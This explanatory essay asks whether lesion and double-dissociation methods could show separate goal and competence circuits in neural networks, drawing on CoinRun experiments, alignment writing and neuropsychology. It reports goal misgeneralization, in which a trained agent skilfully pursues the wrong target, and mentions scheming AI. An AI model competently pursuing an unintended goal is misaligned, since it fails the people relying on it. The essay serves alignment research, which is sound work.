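# Double dissociation as a test for separate goal and competence circuits in neural networks

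## Two ways a trained agent can fail, and the lesion argument for telling them apart

A double dissociation is a pattern of evidence from neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage affects the mind. One injury impairs one ability and spares another, while a different injury, usually in a different patient, does the reverse. Neuropsychologists have long taken this pattern as a sign that the two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. Researchers can run the same sort of experiment far more freely on an artificial neural network, because they can switch off any part of it and see what changes. For AI safety, the two functions of interest are what a trained network pursues and how well it can achieve whatever it pursues. If different parts of the network handle these functions, engineers might one day be able to correct a system's aims without affecting its abilities. That is much less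 likely if the same parts handle both.

The video game CoinRun illustrates the distinction. The player starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and other obstacles, and finishes by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The only reward was 10 points for the coin. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

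In one follow-up, the researchers tested what the agent had learned to pursue by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which fits "move right" better than "get to the wall". However, another part of the same network, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just in front of the wall. The coin also had some influence, since the trained agent missed it somewhat less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated for an agent that ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the failure far less common.

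In goal misgeneralization, a trained system keeps its abilities in a new setting but competently pursues something other than the intended goal. A capability failure occurs when the system does badly in the new setting because it can no longer do the task. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck and so reached neither the coin nor the end of the level. Reward is low in both kinds of failure, so the score alone cannot distinguish them.

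Their formal version of the distinction starts from the path $\tau$ that a system traces through its environment. One explanation of the path is an agent with some reward function $R$. The other is a device $d$, a fixed table of reactions to whatever is in front of it. Averaging over all candidate rewards and all candidate devices, each weighted by a prior probability $\eta$, gives two likelihoods:

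$$p_{agt}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{dev}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new setting is low but $p_{agt}(\tau)$ is, on average, larger than $p_{dev}(\tau)$. Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent had produced a path leading efficiently to the goal's former location, as high as for a path to the true goal. The probability was 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it reached a memorized route. The sums soon become intractable in larger environments, so the diagnosis for CoinRun relies on observing the agent's behavior.

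Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, drop the restriction to reinforcement learning but require that the system still be capable of the intended task, which they take to mean that it could be tuned to do the task well with little training compared with learning it from scratch. In one of their examples, a single agent shows both failures. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. It got stuck near the top of the map when its view was flipped upside down. When the expert was replaced by a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles and accumulated negative reward.

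Shah and colleagues define the failure by behaviour, and they state that their definition does not require the system to have an internal representation of a goal, or any "desire" to pursue one. The definition could therefore apply to a CoinRun agent with nothing inside it that anyone would call a goal. If training had produced only a few hundred reflexes, such as jumping right at a pit or an enemy and running right otherwise, the agent would pursue the right-hand end very competently. But the aim would be part of every reflex, so no lesion could remove it and leave the skill intact.

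### A goal slot and an engine

In the opposite picture, the network has two parts, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine" in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). The engine includes a model of the world, the ability to reason from ends to means, and the system's other abilities. According to Carlsmith, much of the debate about AI risk assumes this picture, in that people argue over which goal a future system will have while holding its abilities roughly constant.

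A lesion experiment could test the hypothesis that a network contains separate goal and competence circuits. The goal circuit would be the set of parts that determines which outcome the network pursues, and the competence circuit would be the set that determines how well the network can reach any outcome.

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (who posts as johnswentworth), proposes a plan called "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the network's internal concept for whatever people want it to aim at, such as the user's intention, then find the internal process that searches for plans and make that concept its target. The plan works only if such a process exists and takes its target as an input. A follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), argues that it might. Wentworth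 defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. Humans plainly do something like this. Wentworth's example is a colleague who has had to house 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates, and who worked out how to do each. Wentworth also expects training to favour compact solutions, and a planner that serves many goals is compact.

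Rohin Shah, whose definition appears above, replied that trained systems probably won't contain a search that anyone can retarget. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations cannot compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the selection happens in whatever process proposed those plans. Shah gave the example of A*, a search algorithm that estimates the remaining distance to decide which path to extend next. Pointing A* at a new goal requires changing the estimate as well as the goal. Wentworth answered that many such shortcuts depend on the environment and work for any goal in it. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination. Another commenter brought up the chess program Stockfish, whose fast judgements of which moves tend to win would be no use to a player who only wanted to have as many pawns as possible.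 Shah ended by granting that a network could plausibly learn a search of Wentworth's kind, but he still expected real systems to rely mostly on methods tuned to their training.

This disagreement affects what we should expect a lesion to do. If the shortcuts serve every goal, damaging them should make the agent less skilled at pursuing all of them. If they serve only one, the same damage would impair the agent's pursuit of that goal but not others, and an observer could easily mistake it for damage to the goal itself.

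Carlsmith does not claim that the clean picture is right. The alternative is "messy" goal-directedness, in which aims emerge from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that are active in particular situations, and final goals, subgoals, abilities and beliefs are hard to tell apart. Carlsmith suspects that humans fall somewhere between the two, and gives the example of two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages so he can donate them to animal welfare. Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will keep him from handling the animals efficiently. A lesion that removed Bob's compassion would stop him caring where the wages went and also make him better at the job, so his aim and his performance would change together.

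Some more pessimistic researchers expect the first artificial minds to be heaps of kludges with no separate goal, whose behavior will depend on how they happen to resolve their internal conflicts. Builders would then be unlikely to produce a stable goal slot unless they chose their methods for that purpose. These researchers allow that a superintelligence may eventually reorganize itself into a cleaner design. If they are right, a search for a goal circuit in present networks could fail because none exists yet.

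### The argument from lesions

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955 in connection with the similar problem of how to prove that a function has its own place in the brain. A patient who does much better on one task than on another shows a single dissociation. This is weak evidence of separate machinery, because the second task may just be harder, and any damage would then tend to impair it first. Two patients with opposite single dissociations make a double dissociation. Difficulty alone can't explain that, since each task would have to be harder than the other.

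Bullinaria's 2005 book chapter *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives a standard example from reading. A patient called KT, who had surface dyslexia, could read every regular word and every made-up word, but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which break the usual pronunciation rules. Another patient, WB, who had phonological dyslexia, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. A natural explanation is that skilled readers have two routes from print to sound. They read irregular words by looking them up in memory and made-up words by applying spelling rules. On this account, KT's injury would have damaged the look-up route and WB's the rule route.

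On this account, each route is a module, a component that performs one function and that an injury can damage without damaging others. Modules are the most natural explanation for a double dissociation, but inferring them can be a mistake, because some systems without modules produce the same pattern.

### Lesions in a network

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. Training adjusts the weights. In networks that process images, many units are copies of a single detector applied at different positions in the image, and these copies form a channel. For example, one channel of a CoinRun network might respond to buzzsaws anywhere on the screen.

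*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature may be one unit or a combination of several. Combinations matter because a single unit can respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found a unit in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Disabling that unit would disturb the network's handling of both cats and cars.

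Ablation is the counterpart of a brain lesion. The researcher disables part of a network by replacing its activity with zero, its average, or its activity on another input, and then measures what the network can still do. Unlike an injury, an ablation is reversible, so the researcher can test two ablations separately in the same network instead of comparing two patients.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) produced a small double dissociation in CoinRun, described in *Understanding RL Vision*. They trained their own network on the game and identified features it used to recognize objects. They then edited the weights to stop one chosen feature from reaching later layers, which came close to deleting a single channel, and ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels. The original network lost 0.37% of levels to buzzsaws and 0.16% to enemies moving left. Blocking the buzzsaw feature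 raised losses to buzzsaws to 12.76%, while losses to left-moving enemies stayed at 0.16%. Blocking the feature for left-moving enemies raised losses to those enemies to 4.69%, while losses to buzzsaws were 0.36%.

The separation was good, though not perfect. Hilton and colleagues report no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, yet the second edit also raised losses to right-moving enemies from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps because enemies can change direction. The first edit also didn't blind the agent to buzzsaws completely. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it lost 32.20% of levels to them, more than the edited network did, so the edited network must have had another way to detect them.

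Dodging buzzsaws and dodging enemies are both skills, however, and both serve the same end. A test of the goal-slot hypothesis needs one lesion that redirects the agent and another that makes it clumsy. It also needs two measurements that do not contaminate each other. In CoinRun, the place the agent makes for when the coin and the right-hand end are far apart could measure what it pursues, and the rate at which it dies or gets stuck, wherever it was heading, could measure its skill. The damage to skill would have to be partial. An agent that cannot move sensibly at all, like the one with the upside-down view, gives no sign of what it is after, so nobody could say that its goal had survived. A lesion to the goal carries the converse risk, because an agent left with no aim may wander about and look incompetent. The experimenter would want to see it still clearing pits and avoiding enemies,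 and preferably heading somewhere new. With those precautions, separate circuits predict this pattern:

| Part disabled | What the agent pursues | Skill at reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal circuit | Changed: it stops making for the right-hand end and heads for something else, such as the coin | Spared: it dies or gets stuck no more often than before |
| Competence circuit | Spared: it still makes for the right-hand end | Impaired: it dies or gets stuck more often, whatever it is heading for |

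## What a double dissociation can and cannot establish

Results that matched this table would be good evidence for separate circuits, but not proof, because a double dissociation rules out only some of the rival explanations.

Teuber's own example was damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, which impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Davies (2010) explains in *Double Dissociation* that even if the ability to tell them apart by touch survives, both abilities might depend on the temporal lobes, with the visual one more easily disrupted. The psychologist Karl Lashley had found something similar in rats. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's memory of a complex maze, while destroying as much as 50% left its memory of a simpler maze intact.

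Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, give the familiar example of the many people who can walk normally but hardly run at all. Running uses the same legs, heart and lungs as walking but works them harder, so a moderate loss of stamina affects running first.

Teuber's second patient, with damage somewhere else, would lose touch but not sight. This would rule out the explanation that one task is simply harder than the other, and it would suggest that vision does not depend on the area damaged in this patient. Presumably no one can run but not walk, so walking and running would correctly fail the same test.

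The argument had an early success with memory. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. That fitted a patient called HM, who could not commit new events to long-term memory after brain surgery but could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. HM had apparently lost something that long-term memory needs in addition to short-term memory. Another patient, KF, had suffered a severe head injury and could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material normally. A psychologist who later studied KF had at first told a colleague that this was theoretically impossible. KF's results mattered so much because the leading theory had ruled them out, and Davies describes how they shifted support towards models with a second route into long-term memory.

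### Opposite patients with one shared resource

A double dissociation can still arise from a single system if the two tasks draw on it differently. Suppose tasks A and B both depend on one resource, such as a pool of working neurons. The score on B is the percentage of the resource that remains. Task A can tolerate more loss, so its score stays high under moderate damage and then falls sharply.

| Patient | Resource left | Score on A | Score on B |
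|---|---|---|---|
| Mild damage | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Severe damage | 40% | 20% | 40% |

The two patients differ only in how much of the same resource they have lost, yet the mildly damaged patient is much better at A than B, and the severely damaged patient is better at B than A. An observer who compared only the two scores within each patient would see opposite dissociations and might infer two modules. Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, lists this resource artefact among the errors that can affect inferences from patients, along with differences that existed before the injury and reorganization of the brain afterwards.

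The remedy is to compare the patients with each other on each task. In the table, the mildly damaged patient scores higher on both. Davies, following Shallice's earlier book, therefore asks for a cross-over, in which one patient does significantly better on A and the other on B. A single resource cannot produce that pattern if losing some of it never improves either score, because the patient with more of it would do at least as well on both tasks.

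Neuropsychologists often require instead that each patient score in the normal range on one task and below it on the other. Davies points out that this isn't quite enough, because the difference between the patients on a task could still be due to chance. If the normal range on task B begins at 80%, a patient who scores 79% counts as impaired and one who scores 81% counts as normal. A stricter test also requires that the two patients' scores on each task differ by more than chance would explain. The CoinRun edits described earlier pass this test comfortably. The network with its buzzsaw feature blocked lost more levels to buzzsaws than the network with its enemy feature blocked, and fewer to left-moving enemies.

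### When one change helps one task and hurts the other

The cross-over test assumes that damage never improves performance. Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argue in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that without such assumptions, a single process can produce double dissociations as well as single ones.

In a hypothetical memory test, people study a list of words and then see a mixture of old words from the list and new ones. They say "yes" to any word they think they studied. A healthy person gets 90% of both the old and the new words right. One patient has become too ready to say "yes", and scores 98% on old words but 40% on new ones. Another has become too cautious, and scores 40% on old words but 98% on new ones. Each patient is impaired on the task that the other performs normally. Yet they differ from the healthy person, and from each other, only in their readiness to say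 "yes".

This possibility is hard to dismiss for goals, because losing a goal might make an agent better at a task. Bob, Carlsmith's animal-loving factory worker, would handle the animals more efficiently if he lost his compassion. Similarly, an agent that spends time looking for coins might reach the end of a level more reliably if it stopped looking.

Dunn and Kirsner's remedy is to look for a pattern they call reversed association. To see it in the memory test, plot each person as a dot, with the score on old words on the horizontal axis and the score on new words on the vertical axis. The cautious patient is at the upper left, the healthy person is near the upper right, and the patient who says "yes" too readily is at the far right, lower down. One falling curve passes through all three dots. Now add someone with a poor memory, who gets 60% on both kinds of word. This dot is below and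 to the left of the healthy person's, so both scores rise between these two people, whereas between the two patients one score rises as the other falls. No curve that always rises or always falls can pass through all four dots, so the people cannot differ only in how readily they say "yes"; they also differ in how well they remember the words.

The argument depends on monotonicity, the assumption that as the underlying quantity increases, a given score only ever moves in one direction. Different scores may move in different directions and by different amounts. If a single quantity $p$ produces scores $t_1 = g_1(p)$ and $t_2 = g_2(p)$, and both functions are strictly monotonic, then

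$$t_2 = g_2\big(g_1^{-1}(t_1)\big)$$

which is also monotonic. The dots must therefore lie on a curve that only rises or only falls. Henson states the logic in a similar way. One module, together with monotonic measurements, excludes certain patterns, so observing such a pattern implies more than one module only if the measurements really are monotonic. That assumption can fail. A game-playing agent might do best at a moderate pace and worse when it is either hasty or slow. Its scores on two kinds of level could then zigzag as its pace changed, with nothing else in the network altered.

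Two lesions produce a reversed association if each badly impairs one task and also causes a small but real loss on the other. The intact network then beats both damaged versions on both tasks, while each damaged version beats the other on one task. Oddly, a perfectly clean double dissociation, in which the score on the spared task does not change at all, might not be a reversed association, because the intact network could be in the middle of a single scale, like the healthy person in the memory test. A clean result also depends on showing that a lesion had no effect on the spared task. This can never quite be shown, because the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect.

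### Counting processes with state-trace analysis

State-trace analysis, which Bamber introduced in 1979, applies the same kind of plot to a set of experimental conditions. Researchers plot one score against the other and check whether a single monotonic curve fits all the points. If no such curve fits, at least two underlying quantities must have changed, again assuming monotonicity. If one fits, a single quantity is enough to explain the data, although several could have changed together.

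Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, used the method to re-examine evidence for two kinds of human reasoning, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and deliberate. In one experiment, people judged whether arguments were logically valid, and some had to answer quickly. Time pressure made them rely less on logic and more on whether the conclusion was believable, which the experimenters took as a sign of two processes. Stephens and colleagues plotted how often people accepted each of four types of argument with time pressure against how often they accepted it without. The four points fell very close to one rising curve, so a single quantity, such as how strong an argument seems, could have produced them.

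Standard statistical tests can indicate two processes when one would explain the data, because they assume that equal changes in the underlying quantity produce equal changes in the score. This can't be true near 0% or 100%, where the score has little room to fall or rise. Stephens and colleagues reanalyzed data without this assumption from nine papers on reasoning and 28 on category learning, all of which supporters of two-process theories had treated as important evidence. Many of the dissociations disappeared, including most of those in category learning.

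Evidence that passes the test may also fail to hold up when the experiment is modified. *The dimensionality of perceptual category learning* (Newell, Dunn and Kalish, 2010) reanalysed an experiment in which some people had to learn categories while holding other information in memory, and found an apparently two-dimensional plot. It then reported three modified versions of the experiment, all of which pointed to a single resource.

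Even a robust two-dimensional plot doesn't have to mean that there are two systems. In *State-Trace Analysis*, Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) trained copies of a small neural network, with 20 hidden units, to predict sequences that followed one of two rules. Some copies had a learning rate of 0.15 and others 0.4, so the second group adjusted its connections by larger steps after each error. The networks differed only in this setting, and no part of them was specific to either rule. Yet when learning of one rule was plotted against learning of the other, the two learning rates traced separate curves. A statistical model that included the learning rate explained 98.1% of the variation, compared with 94.6% without it. State-trace analysis is a way to count the quantities that vary, and those quantities don't have to be separate parts that a lesion could remove.

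Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, found a further limit. Dunn and Kirsner had maintained that a reversed association requires processes that are functionally independent, so that neither determines the other. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counter-example in which a process $p_1$ completely determines another, $p_2 = -p_1^2$. Suppose that the score on one task is the sum of the two processes, while the score on the other depends on $p_2$ alone:

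$$t_1 = p_1 + p_2 = p_1 - p_1^2 \qquad t_2 = p_2 = -p_1^2$$

As $p_1$ grows from 0 to 0.5, $t_1$ rises from 0 to 0.25 while $t_2$ falls. Beyond 0.5, both fall. This is a reversed association, because the scores first move in opposite directions and then together, even though nobody could change $p_2$ without changing $p_1$. So even if aims and skill are distinct quantities in a network, an engineer might not be able to adjust one without changing the other.

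Stronger assumptions allow stronger conclusions. Kadlec and van Rooij show that a simple cross-over rules out both a single process and two linked ones, provided that more of each process always helps both tasks and that linked processes rise and fall together. These assumptions are close to the one behind Shallice's cross-over test, and researchers would need to defend them for the system they were studying.

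### Different tasks with the same machinery

A double dissociation can still have several explanations after researchers have ruled out a single shared resource. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines trying to infer how digestion works without looking inside the body. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. People digest both foods with the same system, apart from some small chemical differences, but this pattern would suggest a separate system for each. No matter how extreme it is, a double dissociation can reflect a tiny specialized component attached to machinery that both tasks share.

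Two tasks can show a double dissociation even if neither needs a specialized component. Chater's example is a javelin thrower and a shot-putter who both get blisters from overpractice, but on different parts of the hand. Each can still do the other's event, although both events use the whole body. Back-up strategies can also produce a double dissociation. Someone who injures their writing hand can pick fruit with the other one but can't write properly on a blackboard, while someone with injured legs can write on the board from a chair but can't pick fruit. Both tasks normally use the hand and the legs, and the double dissociation arises only because there is a substitute for the hand in one task and for the legs in the other.

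Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, describes a system with two modules in sequence. Naming a rectangle and naming an oval both require both modules, but ovals demand more of the first module and rectangles demand more of the second. Partial damage to the first module therefore abolishes naming of ovals but not rectangles, and partial damage to the second abolishes naming of rectangles but not ovals. This double dissociation correctly suggests that there are two modules, but it would be wrong to infer that either task can be done without one of them. Glymour concludes that identifying a system's structure from patterns of deficits is "hopeless" unless researchers already have good reason to believe that some tasks demand more of particular parts than other tasks do.

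It is hard to learn from patients how each ability declines as damage increases, because each injury happens once and researchers can't control its extent. With an artificial network, a researcher can disable 10% of a suspected circuit, then 20%, and so on, and plot the decline in each ability. Testing both lesions in one network also removes the differences between individuals that worried Shallice.

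Shallice, quoted by Davies, also describes a double dissociation that involves no modules. One patient is blind 15 degrees from the centre of the visual field but sees perfectly at 9 degrees, while another has the reverse problem. The brain cells that handle the two positions belong to one continuous map. Studies by Plaut, by Bullinaria and Chater, and by Chater and Ganis have simulated lesions in systems of known structure to test whether damage produces misleading patterns of this sort.

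Shallice nonetheless defends the method, arguing that the risk of artefacts is low when a dissociation is very large or the better score is normal. In the best-studied areas, such as reading and short-term memory, conclusions from patients also agree with those from healthy people, which Shallice takes as a strong sign that the artefacts are not critical. Research on goals in neural networks has no comparable body of independent results to check against.

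Chater denies that double dissociation is a reliable general principle for discovering mental structure, but accepts that data from patients can constrain theories. Even a single dissociation can be powerful if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. Davies takes quite a similar position, arguing that neuropsychologists never needed a special rule for inferring modules from double dissociations. Like other scientists, they use inference to the best explanation, choosing the theory that best accounts for all the evidence. Davies remarks that critics have published papers with titles like "Why double dissociations don't mean much", whereas nobody writes one called "Reaction times don't mean much", even though no evidence of any kind entails the theory that explains it.

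In *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* (online 2022), the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that inferences based on dissociations are better justified than the inferences from function to structure that are common in cognitive neuroscience. Chater thinks that brain imaging faces many of the same problems as lesion evidence, since two tasks can produce different hot spots of activity while sharing nearly all their machinery.

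Davies's account seems the most useful for networks because it directs attention to the competing explanations. In the CoinRun experiment, separate detectors explain the results far better than a single scale of attention with buzzsaws at one end and enemies at the other, because the researchers blocked two different features, each chosen because it responded to one of those obstacles.

One competing explanation for an agent's apparent goals is the bundle of reflexes described earlier. A single lesion that redirected the agent and left it equally skilled would be strong evidence against this explanation, much as KF's memory was against the 1960s model. Chater's tiny components are also less of a worry here than in psychology, because if a few units set the aim and the rest of the network serves every aim, the network has something very like a goal slot.

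### Separating what an agent wants from what it can do

A patient can try to read irregular words or made-up words on request. An agent's goal is harder to test because the agent reveals it by reaching it, or at least by moving competently toward it. Any measure of what the agent pursues is therefore also partly a measure of its skill.

Consider an imaginary agent in a game like CoinRun. Each level forks, with a coin at the end of one branch and the exit at the end of the other, and the run stops when the agent reaches either. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent heads for the coin, and $c$ the probability that it reaches whatever it heads for. If $c$ is the same on both branches, then

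$$P(\text{coin}) = c\,q \qquad P(\text{exit}) = c\,(1-q)$$

The intact agent has a competence of 0.95 and a coin preference of 0.30. One lesion mainly changes its preference, and another reduces only its competence.

| Version | Competence $c$ | Preference for coin $q$ | Reaches coin | Reaches exit | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.30 | 28.5% | 66.5% | 5.0% |
| Goal lesion | 0.93 | 0.80 | 74.4% | 18.6% | 7.0% |
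| Competence lesion | 0.40 | 0.30 | 12.0% | 28.0% | 60.0% |

Suppose the designers wanted the agent to collect coins and recorded only how often it did so. The goal lesion slightly reduces the agent's competence, but it raises the score from 28.5% to 74.4%, so the agent would appear far more capable. After the competence lesion, the agent heads for coins exactly as often as before, but the score falls to 12%, so it would seem to pursue coins less.

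Recording both destinations shows that the competence lesion makes the agent reach both less often, while the goal lesion makes it reach the coin more often and the exit less often. Together with the intact agent's results, these form a reversed association, which cannot be explained by a single quantity on which both success rates depend monotonically. The researcher can also recover the original competence value by adding the two success rates, and the original preference value by dividing the coin's rate by that total. For the competence lesion, the total is 40% and the coin's share is 12/40, or 0.30.

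This calculation fails if one destination is harder to reach. Suppose the coin's branch has more pits, and a different competence lesion leaves the agent with a 20% chance of surviving that branch and a 60% chance of surviving the other. The agent still heads for the coin in 30% of runs, but it reaches the coin in 6% and the exit in 42%, so the coin accounts for 12.5% of its successes. A researcher who read that share as a preference would wrongly conclude that the lesion had more than halved how often the agent heads for the coin.

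The experimenter therefore needs to measure separately whether the agent can reach each destination and whether it tries to. The agent's first turn at the fork, before any pits, is a fairly direct measure of which destination it is trying to reach. To measure ability, the experimenter could offer one destination at a time and count successes, which here would give 20% for the coin and 60% for the exit. Dividing the original success rates by these gives the correct preferences, 0.06/0.20 = 0.30 for the coin and 0.42/0.60 = 0.70 for the exit.

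An agent with no interest in coins may ignore one even when there is nothing else to reach, and that would look like inability. Shah and colleagues' definition of capability suggests a way to distinguish the two. The experimenter could train copies of the intact and damaged networks to collect coins and compare how quickly they succeed. The training would have to be short because it might also repair some of the damage, and the experimenter would have to measure the original agent's preferences separately.

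Losing skill can also change an agent's choices without changing what it values. Suppose an agent values the coin at 2 and the exit at 1, and multiplies each value by its chance of getting there. With a 95% chance of reaching either, the coin is worth 1.9 and the exit 0.95, so the agent heads for the coin. If damage reduces its chances to 20% for the coin and 60% for the exit, the coin is worth 0.4 and the exit 0.6, so it heads for the exit. An experimenter who looked only at its first turn at the fork would wrongly infer a new goal. The experimenter could check by making the two branches equally easy for the damaged agent, which should then choose the coin again.

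An agent that can't detect coins is hard to distinguish from one that is indifferent to them. If a lesion disabled the part of the network that detects coins, the agent would stop heading for them but still cross pits and reach the exit as well as before. This is almost exactly the result predicted for a goal lesion. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would have to test whether the network could still use the sight of a coin in some other way, for example as a landmark that shows which branch leads to the exit.

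## Animal experiments: wanting, liking and knowing

Neuroscientists who study reward in animals have faced the same difficulty, because most measures of how much a rat values food depend on what the rat does, such as how much it eats, which food it chooses or how often it presses a lever. If a brain injury makes the rat stop, the rat may have lost its enjoyment of food, its urge to get it, its knowledge of where to find it or its control over its legs and jaws. To tell these apart, researchers needed a measure of value that works even when the animal isn't seeking food.

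### Measuring pleasure without pursuit

The taste reactivity test is such a measure. An experimenter implants a thin tube that opens inside a rat's cheek. Later, the experimenter pumps a millilitre of liquid through the tube over one minute while a camera films the rat's face from below. The rat doesn't have to approach the liquid, choose it or work for it. A sweet liquid makes the rat stick out its tongue and lick its paws, while bitter quinine makes it gape, shake its head and rub its chin. Researchers play the video in slow motion to count these reactions. Newborn babies, apes and monkeys make similar faces at sweet and bitter tastes.

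Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, use "liking" for the evaluation behind these reactions, and "wanting" for the process that makes a reward attractive and motivates an animal to work for it. They use quotation marks because neither has to be conscious. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that science cannot settle whether animals feel anything when they react. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, replies that nobody can be certain of another person's feelings either, and that people have emotional reactions they don't notice. In one experiment, thirsty volunteers saw happy faces too briefly to be aware of them. Their reported mood did not change, but they poured and drank more of a fruit drink than after neutral faces. A dissociation only requires that the rat's reactions depend on an evaluation, whether or not the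 rat feels it.

The reactions seem to be more than reflexes, because the same taste can produce opposite reactions in an intact rat. The brainstem generates the basic movements, and a rat whose brainstem has been disconnected from its forebrain still makes them. But an intact rat that falls ill after a sweet drink later gapes at that drink, and a rat with a disconnected forebrain cannot learn to do this. A rat short of salt reacts with pleasure to very salty water that it would normally find disgusting. Some critics suggested that such experiences change the sensation, so that the sweet drink now tastes bitter. Berridge and Robinson point out that people who develop an aversion to a sweet food say it tastes as sweet as before, but unpleasant.

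### Less dopamine and more

Neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine into several forebrain regions, including the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum. In the 1980s the leading theory was that dopamine produces the pleasure of rewards. Rats that lose nearly all their dopamine neurons will starve to death surrounded by food. On that theory, they starve because food no longer gives them pleasure.

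Berridge and Robinson tested this by injecting 28 rats with a toxin that kills dopamine neurons and 10 others with harmless fluid. They fed the animals through a stomach tube and studied only those that refused all food, to see whether "liking" could survive a complete loss of "wanting". Twelve rats ate nothing voluntarily throughout the first series of tests. They had lost an average of 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74% in the nucleus accumbens. Eight had lost more than 98% in the neostriatum, and three had lost more than 99% in both regions.

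The twelve rats showed about as much pleasure at sugar as the controls did, and more at a strong solution than at a weak one. They could also revise their evaluations. After the researchers gave them a new sweet drink three times, each time followed by an injection that causes illness, the dopamine-depleted rats switched from licking to gaping as much as controls did. Diazepam, a sedative that makes food more palatable to normal rats, also increased their positive reactions to sugar.

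The evidence on near-total depletion comes from three rats. All three learned to gape at the drink, though one gave as many positive reactions as before. Diazepam raised their positive reactions from an average of 4.65 to 14.3, but with so few animals the change was not statistically significant. A modest loss of "liking" can easily go undetected in small groups, but the pleasure theory predicted a large loss, since these animals had stopped eating altogether.

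An inability to move also doesn't fully explain why the rats didn't eat. Dopamine loss impairs movement, but the depleted rats made the same tongue and paw movements as the controls, and in other experiments such rats groomed themselves at least as much as normal ones. They didn't use these movements to eat, even with food under their noses.

Extra dopamine also affects "wanting" more than "liking", according to *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003). The mutant mice had only 10% of the normal amount of a protein that clears away released dopamine, which raised the level of dopamine outside their cells by 70%. The twelve mutants ate 21% more than twelve normal mice. They also learned more quickly to run down an alley to a piece of sweet breakfast cereal. They didn't run any faster, but during training they paused 1.3 times per trial,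 compared with 15.2 for normal mice, and turned back 2.5 times instead of 12.5. The normal mice caught up with enough practice.

The researchers then let the mice drink sugar solutions and scored their facial expressions for five seconds after each bout, so that mice would not score higher just for drinking longer. The mutants showed no more pleasure than normal mice at the two weaker concentrations, and less at the strongest. Electrically stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, has a similar effect in rats. It activates dopamine neurons along with many others, and the rats eat avidly, but their faces show no extra pleasure and, if anything, more disgust.

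### Opioid hotspots and the missing half

Other chemicals do raise "liking". Morphine injected into part of the nucleus accumbens increases a rat's positive reactions to sweetness. Later experiments found several "hedonic hotspots", small areas where opioids and certain other drugs strengthen these reactions.

Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, reported another hedonic hotspot in the olfactory tubercle, a region at the base of the forebrain that receives information about smells. The researchers placed injection tubes in its inner front part in 13 rats and its outer front part in 12. On different days, they tested each rat with DAMGO, which activates the mu-opioid receptor, as morphine does; orexin, a natural brain chemical; muscimol, which inhibits neurons; and a control fluid. They used a weak sugar solution, at 1%, so that the rats' reactions to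 it had room to increase.

In the inner part, positive reactions rose to 173% of the control level with DAMGO, 183% with orexin and 198% with muscimol. The drugs didn't visibly change the rats' faces until the sugar arrived, so they seem to have amplified the response to a taste, not produced one. In the outer part, none of the drugs increased positive reactions, and DAMGO reduced them to 61% of the control level. The two parts therefore differ in their effects on "liking", but the results don't separate "liking" from "wanting", because Murata and Berridge did not measure how much the rats ate or how hard they would work for food.

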